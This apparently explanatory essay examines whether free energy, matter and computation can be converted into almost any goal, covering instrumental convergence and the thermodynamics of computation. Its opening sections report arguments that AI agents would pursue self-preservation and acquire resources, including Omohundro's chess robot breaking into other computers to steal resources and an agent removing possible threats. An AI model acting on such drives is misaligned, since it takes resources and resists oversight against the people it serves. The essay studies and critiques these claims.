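# Free energy, matter and computation as all-purpose resources: how far they convert into any goal

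## What does it mean to say that energy and matter can serve almost any goal?

Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence treat free energy, matter and computation as nearly all-purpose physical resources, by which they mean that an agent with enough of them, and with good enough technology, could turn them into almost anything it wanted. They infer that nearly every capable agent has a reason to collect these resources, and that an observer can predict a machine will have this reason without knowing what the machine is for.

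A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. One person's final goal may be to see Venice and another's to put a child through school, and money helps with both. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the thesis interests people who worry about AI because they can use it to predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing anything about its final ones, so long as the agent is minimally competent at matching means to ends.

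### Omohundro's four resources

An early form of the claim comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who in 2007 ran a company called Self-Aware Systems. Speaking that September at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, Omohundro (2007) argued that anything one might want to do, computational or physical, requires four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy. For almost any goal, he added, more of them means better results. Computation is not on the list because a machine gets its computation by spending the other four. (Physicists draw up the list a little differently. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, name time, energy, entropy and free energy as what computational work requires.)

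Omohundro was writing about self-improving systems, which are programs that understand their own workings and can rewrite them. He expected such programs to end up behaving like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. He described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". The resources are matter, free energy, time and space, and the system uses them to produce whatever its utility function scores highly. A wealth-seeking agent would use them to earn money, and an altruistic one to pursue world peace.

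The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists resource acquisition as one of four "drives", along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His standard example is a robot built only to play chess. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the robot tries to break into other computers and steal resources. At the Singularity Summit, he had said the same robot would want a spaceship, since most matter and energy are in space.

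### Energy that can do work

Omohundro's list includes free energy rather than energy in general. The difference is important because energy is never used up. The Open University teaches that every appliance that "uses" energy converts one form of it into others. The total stays the same, but the *free energy*, the part that can still do work such as lifting a weight or driving a current, shrinks.

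A charged electric-bicycle battery can do far more work than a tepid bath, even though the bath holds more energy. The battery stores half a kilowatt-hour, or 1.8 million joules. The bath holds 150 kilograms of water at 30°C, in a room at 20°C. According to TU Delft's *Energy use and energy units*, a kilogram of water holds 0.34 million joules more at 90°C than at 10°C, or about 4,250 joules per degree. The bath therefore holds about 6.4 million joules more than it would at room temperature, over three times what the battery stores. But even a perfect heat engine, running on the temperature difference until the bath and room were equally warm, would get only about 0.1 million joules of work from it. The battery can deliver roughly seventeen times as much, enough to carry a rider up a long hill.

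*Entropy* accounts for the gap. It measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what is known of a system: to know that a bath is at 30°C is to know very little about its molecules, which could share out their energy in an enormous number of ways. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall. Heat that leaves the bath carries entropy with it, and the engine cannot make that entropy vanish, so it has to pass most of the heat on to the room. Only the remainder can become work. At constant temperature the formula is

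F = U − TS

where F is the free energy, U the energy, T the temperature in kelvins and S the entropy. For the bath, the temperature that counts is the room's, 293 kelvins. Measured from where the bath will end up once it has cooled, U is about 6.4 million joules and TS about 6.3 million, and the difference is the 0.1 million that the engine can deliver.

Free energy depends on the surroundings. The same bath would have none in a room at 30°C and a good deal more outside in the snow. *Negentropy* is a related measure that doesn't depend on the surroundings. It is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy the system could have at the same energy. A well-insulated bath with hot water at one end and cold at the other has some negentropy, and a small engine could run on the temperature difference. Once the water is stirred, the bath has the same energy but no negentropy, so the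 engine can no longer run.

### Bostrom's stronger sentence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and gave the idea its usual wording. He imagines agents with final goals that no human shares, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. He argues that even these agents would have reason to gather resources. He also considers the objection that a superintelligent machine with no rivals might stop once it had enough hardware to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, to gain status, friends or a mate, and such a machine would have none of these reasons.

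Bostrom replies that the value of a resource depends on what one can do with it, and this depends on the technology. With mature technology, he writes, basic resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal". (His list of them runs "time, space, and matter, and other forms of free energy", which is loose, since time and space are not forms of free energy at all. Matter can be a store of it: hydrogen is a building material and also a fuel for fusion.)

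Bostrom's claim is stronger than the one Omohundro began with. Hardly anyone would dispute that matter and free energy are necessary for every project. But a resource can be necessary for a goal without being convertible into it, as an oven is necessary for baking bread but can't be made into bread. Bostrom's sentence implies that the basic resources are close to *sufficient*, since an agent that has them and the technology to use them needs little else. Omohundro's joke about converting resources into utility suggests something similar, though his argument for it starts from what projects require.

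Much of the claim's appeal comes from the uses Bostrom lists for surplus resources. More computation would let the superintelligence run faster and for longer, or create further lives and whole civilizations, physical or simulated. More matter and energy would provide backup systems and perimeter defences. He thinks such projects could easily take more than one planet's worth of resources. New lives are valuable only to an agent whose goal has a place for them, but speed, backups and defences help an agent get whatever it wants, so they do the most to make the claim look general. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet and to compute better ways of using what is on it, and that an agent that wants just 32 paperclips could use them to check its work again and again.

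He adds that once somebody can build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that travel to other stars and copy themselves there, an agent could reach a large part of the observable universe by building one successful probe. Even a slight use for the extra resources would then justify collecting them.

### The condition: mature technology

All of this depends on the phrase "with mature technology", which assumes that every manufacturing and computing process physics permits is available. Nobody has such technology, and Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort. He makes a similar allowance for agents with equally powerful competitors, who may already have taken everything within reach.

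Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, a lecture from October 2007, illustrates what such technology might be like with two designs by the engineer Eric Drexler, both of which existed only on paper. One is a manufacturing machine that weighs about a kilogram, runs on acetone and air, draws 1.3 kilowatts and places atoms exactly where the plans specify. Every hour it would make a kilogram of product for about a dollar, whether that was a laptop, a diamond ring or another machine like itself. The other is a mechanical computer that fits in a cube 400 nanometres on a side and performs a billion operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt, so a kilowatt would run ten billion of them.

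Drexler, who designed the device, was in the audience and interrupted: "you are crediting the device with too much ability". He said it could make a very broad class of working systems, but there were a lot of limits on what it could build. If such machines existed, Bostrom's claim that matter and energy serve almost any goal would sound like a plain description, but these limits bear directly on the word "almost".

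Bostrom treats the technology as a condition that has to hold before resources become so widely useful. Omohundro expected the agents to bring it about, since a system that wants to use its resources efficiently has a motive to develop atomically precise manufacturing if nobody else has. Agents may well have that motive, but it doesn't guarantee that physics allows the technology or that it will arrive in time to be useful. Retellings can omit Bostrom's condition altogether. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, the reference work of an online forum where people discuss AI risk, repeats his sentence almost word for word but leaves out "with mature technology". The omission turns a claim about resources in the hands of an agent with nearly perfect tools into a claim about resources in general.

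### Convertibility, usefulness and pursuit

Three separate claims tend to travel together under the heading of resource acquisition:

- *Convertibility*: an agent can turn generic resources into what its goal asks for. A generic resource is one of which any unit is as good as any other, such as a joule of free energy or a kilogram of hydrogen.
- *Usefulness*: having more of these resources always helps, or nearly always.
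- *Pursuit*: an agent will therefore go after them.

Arguments can move very quickly from the claim that goals require resources to the claim that an agent will seek more of them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, opens by stating that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources can usually bring better outcomes, then concludes in the third sentence that a rational system will "therefore" develop subgoals for getting them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced systems, argues in a single sentence that an agent that only calculates digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, because more resources mean better achievement of its goal.

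Yet any of the three can fail while another holds. A household that wants only one warm bath can easily convert electricity into hot water, but the electricity for a second bath would be convertible without being useful. Conversely, a museum that wants to keep a certain painting safe cannot convert electricity into that painting, but it can use electricity to run the alarms and keep the air dry.

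Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that something can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it. He splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" holds that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. Bostrom links the two with the word "implying", and Thorstad shows that several later authors state only Goal Realization and assume or argue that the rest follows. He offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that even Goal Pursuit is not enough to establish the catastrophes that people fear, since agents would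 have to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The logical point seems right, but how reassuring it is depends on the agent. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank are themselves goals, and a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such scruples. Tarsney asks what an agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but also that many choices cannot be ranked by how much power they give without knowing something about what the agent wants. On his analysis, the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

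Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states the step more carefully than he did three years earlier. He now argues that an agent that aims to play good chess should seek more resources *if* they would improve its chess, which leaves open whether they would. He also mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, to which the drives do not apply, but he thinks such goals do not matter for most real systems.

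What follows is mainly about convertibility. The other two claims depend heavily on it, since an agent that can't turn hydrogen into anything it wants, or into anything that protects what it wants, has little reason to collect hydrogen. A proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano also depends on it. He suggests that an AI might first gather "flexible influence", meaning influence over the future whose use can be decided later. Stored resources keep that choice open only to the extent that they can be converted into whatever someone eventually chooses. We therefore need to know the *conversion rate*, which is how much of what a goal requires can be produced from one unit of a generic resource with the available technology. Bostrom gives no rates, and though he offers the example that basic resources could be converted into life, he doesn't describe how.

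## What makes something a currency, and does free energy qualify?

Hydrogen can be converted into warm baths at a certain rate, much as money buys goods at a price. If free energy could be converted into everything this way, an agent could collect it first and decide later what to use it for. Physicists who work on quantum information call such a resource a *currency*, and their definition lets us check whether free energy is one.

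The definition comes from the study of *resource theories*. In *Resource theories of knowledge* (2015), del Rio, Krämer and Renner describe a resource theory as a set of operations an agent can carry out freely, together with the conversions those operations make possible. The notation A → B means the agent can turn A into B using only those operations. The set of operations may reflect the laws of physics, the limits of someone's equipment or the rules of a game. Bostrom's "mature technology" amounts to a very broad set of them.

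What an agent knows also affects what it can convert. Del Rio and colleagues give the example of Maxwell's demon, who watches a box of gas divided by a partition with a small door. The demon can track every molecule, so it opens the door only for fast molecules heading right and slow ones heading left. One side becomes hot and the other cold, and the demon can run an engine on the difference. Someone with the same door who knows only the gas's volume, temperature and pressure can't get any work out of it.

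### Order and universality

Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, define a currency by two requirements. The requirement of *order* is that a single number, called the value, ranks everything in the currency, and that the ranking matches what converts into what:

C → C′ if and only if Val(C) ≥ Val(C′)

For example, a lifted weight, the physicist's usual picture of stored work, can sink from two metres to one unaided but can't rise again without help.

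*Universality* requires that, for every resource A in some *target set*, enough currency can be converted into A, and A can be converted back into some amount of currency, possibly zero.

A currency need not involve energy. Suppose two laboratories can do anything to their own particles and can telephone each other, but can't exchange particles. A Bell pair is a pair of particles, one in each laboratory, in a joint quantum state that the laboratories can't create under these limits, however much energy they use. With enough Bell pairs, they can produce any other quantum state shared between them, so Bell pairs are their currency.

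### Cost, yield and tightness

Once there is a currency, every resource in the target set has two prices:

- Cost(A) is the lowest value of currency that converts into A.
- Yield(A) is the highest value of currency that A converts into.

(Strictly, these are limits that an agent may approach without quite reaching.) A new car might cost £30,000 and sell for £25,000 the next day. If a piano costs £10,000, the owner of the car can obviously get the piano. In general, whenever the yield of A is greater than the cost of B, A is convertible into B by the chain

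A → C′ → C → B

The agent sells A for C′, reduces C′ to the smaller amount C, and spends C on B. The order requirement guarantees the middle step. The agent doesn't need to know how to turn a car directly into a piano. For a thousand resources, it would need two thousand prices, a buying and a selling price for each, rather than separate recipes for nearly a million pairs.

Cost can never be lower than yield. If it were, an agent could turn a small amount of currency into a larger one by buying A and selling it, which the order requirement rules out. Krämer and del Rio also show that if A converts into B, then A's cost and yield must each be at least as high as B's. These conditions don't always determine whether a conversion is possible. Suppose a second car costs £28,000 and sells for £23,000. The first car's owner can't raise enough by selling it to buy the second, but might find somebody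 willing to swap.

The undecided cases disappear when the currency is *tight*, which means that the amount needed to produce a resource (its cost) equals the amount that can be recovered from it (its yield). Among resources for which the currency is tight, A → B holds exactly when the cost of A is at least the cost of B. According to Krämer and del Rio, most quantum resource theories have no known currency that is tight for the whole target set. In ordinary thermodynamics, work is a tight currency if every process can run reversibly, without losses.

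They also define *fairness*: a currency is fair if prices don't depend on how much of it the buyer already holds. Money is often unfair in this sense, since a rich client may get a discount and a customer with only a large note may get no change. A lifted weight is nearly fair, because raising it by a metre takes practically the same work whether it starts five metres up or fifty.

### Free energy as a price in work

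For large systems in surroundings at a fixed temperature and volume, work meets the test for a currency very well. In *Correlating thermal machines and the second law at the nanoscale*, Müller (2017) summarises the textbook position that a change can happen by itself if it lowers the free energy, and that the drop is the work an agent can get from it. To bring about a change that raises the free energy, the agent has to supply the difference as work.

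Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2011), in *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium*, derived this as a rate of exchange. They let the agent carry out any operation that conserves energy and use as much matter as it likes at the temperature of the surroundings. Given very many copies, they proved, any state out of equilibrium with the surroundings converts into any other, at the rate

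R(A → B) = ΔF(A) / ΔF(B)

where ΔF is how far the free energy of a thing exceeds what it would be at equilibrium. If A has an excess of six units and B an excess of two, each A makes three Bs. No better rate is possible, by an argument that goes back to the engineer Sadi Carnot. If one A could make four Bs while three Bs were enough to remake an A, an agent could go round the loop and get something for nothing. (*The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015), a review, reaches free energy in much the same way, by choosing one state as the "currency" and comparing conversion rates.)

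As a kilogram of water cools from 80°C to a room temperature of 20°C, it gives up 4.18 kilojoules of heat per degree, or about 251 kilojoules in total. Its entropy falls by 4.18 × ln(353/293), or about 0.779 kilojoules per kelvin. An engine running on this heat has to pass that entropy on to the room, which at 293 kelvins takes about 228 kilojoules of heat. At most 23 kilojoules remain as work, enough to lift an 80-kilogram person about 29 metres.

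The minimum work needed to heat the water is also 23 kilojoules. A perfect heat pump, which is the perfect engine run backwards, would use 23 kilojoules of work to draw 228 kilojoules of heat from the room's air and deliver all 251 to the water. Real engines and heat pumps do worse. The table compares the ideal with machines half as good, and with an electric kettle, which draws no heat from the room and so must supply it all itself.

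| Machines | Cost of the hot water in work | Yield of the hot water in work |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect heat pump and engine | 23 kJ | 23 kJ |
| Heat pump and engine half as good | 46 kJ | 11.5 kJ |
| Kettle, with the same half-as-good engine | 251 kJ | 11.5 kJ |

Someone who heats the water with the kettle and then uses it to run the engine recovers less than 5% of the work. Free energy therefore sets a limit on these conversions, which actual machines fall short of. Better machines can bring the work used to heat the water and the work recovered from it closer to 23 kilojoules, but can't push either past it. An agent with the half-as-good engine can't use the water for a task that needs 15 kilojoules, even though it is physically possible to get that much work from it.

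Brandão and colleagues assume an experimenter with complete control over the particles and deliberately don't ask whether the operations are realistic, so their conversion rate is what an agent with perfect tools could get.

### Energy, information and the heat bath

The formula F = U − TS combines energy and entropy, and the temperature of the surroundings determines how much each counts. In *A Resource Theory for Work and Heat*, Sparaciari, Oppenheim and Fritz (2016) removed the surroundings, leaving the agent with a closed system and nothing for free, not even lukewarm matter. They proved, again for very many copies, that two states are interchangeable if and only if they have the same average energy and the same entropy. Each state can be plotted by these two quantities, but no single number ranks all the states. They also had practical cases in mind, such as engines that run too fast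 to exchange heat with their surroundings, and power plants that release enough heat to change theirs.

Energy and *information* are separate resources in this picture. Information here means knowledge of the state a system is in, so a system with low entropy contains a lot of it. Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues (2018), in *The first law of general quantum resource theories*, compare the pair to euros and pounds. A traveller who wants to exchange them needs a bank, and a heat bath, meaning a large body at a steady temperature, can serve as one. It never hands over one resource without taking the other. It has an exchange rate, and the rate does not move because of a customer's transaction. (Only an infinite bath would meet the last condition exactly.)

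The rate at which information converts into work is proportional to the temperature of the surrounding heat bath. If an agent knows which half of a box contains a single gas molecule, it can put a piston in the empty half and let the molecule push it back while the bath supplies heat. This turns one bit of information into kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the bath's temperature. At 20°C, that is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forcing a molecule from an unknown position into a known half takes at least the same amount of work, which is the Landauer bound on erasing a bit. A change in free energy is therefore the change in energy plus the change in information, with information converted into energy at the bath's rate. The value of stored free energy depends on which bath the agent can use later.

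### Many second laws for small systems

Large numbers of particles do much of the work in these results, because fluctuations average out. For a system of a few particles, Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, found that one free energy is not enough. They define a whole family, with one member for each number α from zero upwards:

F_α = kT D_α − kT ln Z, where D_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

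Here pᵢ is the probability that the system is in its i-th state, qᵢ is the same probability at equilibrium with the surroundings, and Z is a constant that depends on the system's energy levels. At α = 1 the formula is taken as a limit, which equals the ordinary free energy. Setting aside quantum superpositions of different energies, a change is possible if and only if none of the free energies in the family increases. The agent may use a *catalyst*, a device that takes part in the process and ends in the state it started in.

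At one extreme of the family, F₀ gives the most work an agent can reliably extract from a state. At the other, the limit for very large α gives the least work that will reliably create it. Müller works through a system with two energy levels that, at equilibrium, is in the lower level with probability 2/3 and in the upper with probability 1/3. Heating it until the two levels are equally likely raises the free energy by only 0.06 kT, but doing so reliably takes kT ln(3/2), or about 0.4 kT, of work. No work can be reliably extracted from the resulting state, because F₀ depends only on which levels are possible, and both were possible from the start. Work is still a currency in this case, but the gap between the work needed and the work recoverable makes it far from a tight one.

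Making many copies together closes the gap, because the work needed per copy approaches 0.06 kT as the number grows. *Correlations as a resource in quantum thermodynamics* (Sapienza, Cerisola and Roncaglia, 2018) shows that even small batches can take less work per copy than single systems if the agent lets the copies become correlated with one another. A kilogram of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, so its value in work is reliable. The extra laws matter for very small machines, and Brandão and colleagues point out that they also apply to large systems with long-range interactions. *The maximum efficiency of nano heat engines depends on more than temperature* (2015) shows that, as a result, the best efficiency of a nanoscale engine depends on the structure of its cold bath as well as on the two temperatures.

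In the 2013 paper, Brandão and colleagues also warn that if a catalyst only has to come back nearly unchanged, with the same error allowed however large it is, an agent can turn any state into any other and even pump heat from cold to hot without supplying work. The work comes from an enormous catalyst whose state barely changes, and they call this embezzling. The ordinary second law holds again if the permitted error is inversely proportional to the number of particles in the catalyst.

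### What work can't buy, and how far catalysts help

Quantum *coherence* is a more serious problem for universality. Here, a system has coherence when it is in a superposition of states with different energies. *Description of quantum coherence in thermodynamic processes requires constraints beyond free energy* (Lostaglio, Jennings and Rudolph, 2014) shows that enough work can drive any change between states without coherence, but no amount of work can create coherence where there was none.

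Coherence is also hard to exchange for work. It adds to a system's free energy, but an agent can't extract that part as work from the system alone. For five qubits (quantum systems with two levels), coherence could make as much as half of the free energy inaccessible in this way. For a thousand qubits, the limit is about 1%.

Later work has recovered much of the simple picture. Earlier results required the catalyst to end up statistically independent of the system it acted on. Müller allows the two to end up correlated, as long as the catalyst's own state, considered by itself, returns exactly to what it was. For states without coherence, the ordinary free energy then determines which changes are possible, as in the simple picture. In his two-level example, a one-qubit catalyst reduces the work required from 0.4 kT to 0.26 kT, and larger catalysts bring it arbitrarily close to 0.06 kT.

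The catalysts can be very large, though, and each has to suit the particular starting and final states. Müller illustrates his proof with a three-level system and an auxiliary system with about 10³⁰ levels, roughly as many as a hundred qubits have together. The agent also can't safely use the same catalyst twice on one system. Converting work into states is better established than converting states into work, because Müller's method for extracting work needs an additional store for entropy. The store changes slightly in each cycle, so the procedure eventually fails, and he calls this part of the answer preliminary.

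Shiraishi and Takagi (2025), in *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics*, extended the result to states with coherence. With a correlated catalyst, an agent can convert one state into another to any desired accuracy if and only if the free energy does not rise, provided that the starting state has some coherence of the kinds the final state needs. A tiny amount is enough, but the agent cannot create coherence from a state that has none. Under these conditions, the agent can store any leftover free energy in another system without loss, as a tight currency requires.

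These theorems show what is possible with the right catalyst, but not how to find or build it. For catalysts that stay uncorrelated, *Catalytic quantum thermodynamics beyond additivity and reduced-state monotones* (2026) notes that the usual conditions typically establish only that a suitable one exists, and that further constraints appear once its size or average energy is limited. So free energy comes very close to being an ideal currency for an agent with a steady heat bath and near-perfect control. It is still a currency for an agent with tools as crude as a kettle, but that agent loses much of it when converting it into another resource and back.

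### The target set

A currency is universal only relative to a target set. In all these theorems, that set consists of physical states, which a physicist can specify by energies and probabilities. Work can produce such states, including hot water, compressed air or a charged battery. The two laboratories that want a Bell pair have different operations and a different target set, and they need another currency. Bostrom's claim that basic resources can serve almost any goal requires the target set to include whatever almost any goal requires. The theorems can't establish that, because they take the target set as given.

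How an agent describes its goal can change how much currency it needs. Krämer and del Rio show that a looser description never requires more currency than a stricter one, since anything that meets the strict description also meets the loose one. Del Rio and colleagues mention a child who would be happy with any dog for her birthday, even though she can tell the breeds apart. Her parents can satisfy her in thousands of ways and need to pay only for the cheapest. If she wants the dog next door, they have to determine whether that dog is in the target set, and they can't do that by measuring its free energy.

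## How much computation can energy and matter buy?

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to use much of its surplus for computation, and physicists can calculate how much computation the basic resources yield more exactly than they can for most other goods. There is no single conversion rate, because a computer performs steps, erases old bits and stores new ones, and each of these draws on a different resource.

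### The price of an erased bit

The Landauer bound came up above as the least work that will force a gas molecule into a known half of a box. It holds for any bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To erase such a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive the bound from the second law and the conservation of energy:

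1. Before the erasure the bit has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has one, and its entropy is zero.
2. Total entropy does not fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at a steady temperature T gain entropy Q/T when heat Q flows into them. Q is therefore at least kT ln 2.
4. The bit has the same energy as a 0 and as a 1, so this heat can't come from the bit. The agent has to supply it as work.

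At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at that temperature.

An ideal machine could get as close to this price as it liked. Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, describe the standard procedure. The agent keeps the bit in contact with its surroundings and very slowly raises the energy E of the state 1. This takes work only while the bit is in that state, which happens with probability

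p = e^(−E/kT) / (1 + e^(−E/kT))

As E rises, the probability p that the bit is in state 1 falls. Integrating p dE from zero to infinity gives the total work, exactly kT ln 2, and in that limit the bit is certain to be 0. The agent can then disconnect the bit from the heat bath and lower the energy of the empty state without doing any work.

Better engineering can't lower the bound, because under the microscopic laws of motion, two different pasts never lead to the same present. If a bit's old value has disappeared from memory, some trace of it must be elsewhere, usually in the motion of molecules, where nobody can read it.

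*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports a test with a single microscopic particle in a liquid. The particle sat in one of two neighbouring traps, left for 0 and right for 1. The experimenters tilted and reshaped the traps until the particle was on the chosen side, wherever it had started, and measured the heat given off. With long, slow cycles, the average heat came down to the Landauer bound. Only the average has to obey the bound, because the heat varies between runs in such a small system. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test with tiny magnetic islands, which agreed with the bound to within two standard deviations.

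Some philosophers and physicists still dispute what Landauer's principle explains. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that the demon produces the required entropy when it measures the molecules. Vaccaro and Barnett cite a calculation in which erasure takes less energy than usual, but only because the earlier measurement took at least that much more, so an agent that has to do both uses no less energy in total. Charles Bennett, the physicist who did most to develop the subject, replies to several critics in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). He grants that the principle is more or less a restatement of the second law, but thinks it is useful because it corrects the common mistaken belief that every act of computing requires some minimum amount of energy.

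### Computing without erasing

Almost every step of an ordinary computer destroys information. An adder that receives 2 and 2 outputs 4, but you can't tell from the 4 alone whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Bennett explains that this waste is avoidable because the program and its input determined the lost data, so the data were not random. The computer therefore uses energy to remove entropy that it didn't need to create.

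Rolf Landauer, who discovered the bound in 1961, considered a computer that kept a record of every step, and gave up the idea because the records would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Bennett, his younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear them:

1. Run the computation forwards, keeping whatever is needed to reverse each step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards until the machine is in its starting state.

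Suppose a machine has four registers that hold 2, 2, 0 and 0. The forward run puts the sum of the first two in the third, giving 2, 2, 4, 0. The machine copies that sum into the fourth, giving 2, 2, 4, 4, and the backward run subtracts it from the third, leaving 2, 2, 0, 4. This process, called *reversible computation*, leaves the machine with its input, its answer and a clean workspace without erasing anything.

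The individual operations have to be reversible too. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so using it twice restores the original bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd shows in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that such gates are enough to build any logic circuit. Each gate can draw energy from a battery to operate and return it afterwards.

The simplest version of Bennett's method runs everything twice, so it takes twice as long as the original computation. Bennett writes that a reversible program need not use much more time or memory than the ordinary one it replaces. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) supports the physics with an experiment in which reversible operations gave off much less heat than the Landauer bound and irreversible ones much more. Bennett points out that cells' copying of DNA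 into RNA appears to be reversible in practice as well as in principle.

### What a reversible computer still has to pay for

If no step has a minimum cost, a joule might seem to buy unlimited computation. Three expenses remain.

Storing a copied answer uses up blank memory, so an agent that keeps its answers will keep needing more. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that preparing N blank bits takes at least N times kT ln 2 of energy, on top of the work of building the memory.

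Errors also force a computer to erase information. Heat occasionally flips a bit, and an error-correcting code can find it and flip it back. But nothing in the program determined which bit flipped, so Bennett's trick can't undo the record of the error. The machine can store that record temporarily in spare memory but must eventually erase it. If errors add ε bits of this information a second, erasing it takes at least εkT ln 2 watts.

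The last energy loss is friction, which is why running with less waste usually means running more slowly. For example, a circuit might represent a 1 by charging a small capacitor. If a switch connects the capacitor to the supply all at once, ½CV² of energy, half of what is drawn, turns into heat in the wiring, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the heat is only about (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance, so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy.

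Bennett and colleagues find the same pattern in the most physically realistic models of reversible computers, where the entropy cost of an operation is inversely proportional to the time it takes. Errors, though, accumulate as time passes, so slowing down eventually stops helping. If friction costs a/t per operation and errors cost bt, the total is

a/t + bt

which is lowest when t = √(a/b). At that speed friction and errors cost the same amount. A slower machine would spend more on correcting errors than it saved on friction.

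An agent in a hurry can instead use more machines. Ten reversible processors, each at a tenth of full speed, do the same work per second as one at full speed, with a tenth of the frictional waste. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) reports that this is why people who design reversible chips hope to sell them for AI, where many processors already work side by side. Using more matter to save energy this way works only when the task splits into parts that can run at the same time.

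### Paying in spins

Erasing a bit can use up a resource other than energy. Vaccaro and Barnett replace the heat bath with a *spin reservoir*, a large collection of particles that each point up or down and have the same energy either way. Most point down. The bit to be erased is another such particle, with down representing 0 and up representing 1.

Suppose 90% of the reservoir's spins point down. The memory particle exchanges spin with the reservoir until it too has a 90% chance of pointing down. The agent then links it to a fresh particle that points down, using an operation that flips the second particle only if the first points up. A 1 now consists of two particles pointing up, which is rarer than a single up particle in a reservoir that mostly points down. After another exchange, the chance of a 1 falls to about 1 in 82, and after a third round to about 1 in 730.

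The agent uses angular momentum instead of work. By Vaccaro and Barnett's formula, the whole erasure takes about 0.11ħ, where ħ is the natural unit of angular momentum. It would take about 17ħ if only 51% of the reservoir's spins were down. The angular momentum required depends on the imbalance among the spins, just as the work required in joules depends on temperature. A reservoir split evenly between up and down would be useless.

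In practice, stray magnetic fields would give the two spin directions slightly different energies, and the agent would have to finish before the spins reached thermal equilibrium with their surroundings. Vaccaro and Barnett accept that a large reservoir would take great effort to build. Sandberg and colleagues add that making one would presumably take work, unless the agent found one in nature.

Both ways of erasing bits use up negentropy. Bennett and colleagues put the amount at one bit of negentropy per erased bit, whatever the temperature of the surroundings. The energy required in joules depends on the temperature T only because the agent dumps its entropy into a bath at that temperature. Sandberg and colleagues infer from this dependence that a civilization should wait for a colder universe, but Bennett and colleagues disagree.

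### The cost of finishing on time

Bérut and colleagues reached the Landauer bound only by going slowly. According to *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024), nobody can reach it exactly with a finite amount of time and energy. *Stochastic thermodynamics*, the theory of heat and work in systems small enough to fluctuate, puts a figure on the cost of hurrying. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, give the formula for a memory that jumps between separate states:

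Q ≥ kT ln 2 + kT / (μt)

Here t is the time the erasure takes and μ is the average number of jumps per second, so μt is the number of jumps the system makes in that time. If it makes a hundred, the extra energy used is at least 0.01 kT, which is negligible. If it makes only one, the extra energy is at least kT, which is more than the Landauer bound.

For a fixed μ, erasing a bit twice as fast doubles the extra term. Basile and Proesmans noticed that the formula also allows μ to rise as t falls, so faster erasure need not produce more heat, although many physicists had taken it to be a general law that it does. They simulated a static memory cell, the six-transistor circuit that processors use for their fastest memory, and had a machine-learning algorithm search for the voltages that would erase it with the least heat. Faster erasures produced less heat, because the cell leaks current whenever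 it is switched on and a shorter erasure gives it less time to leak.

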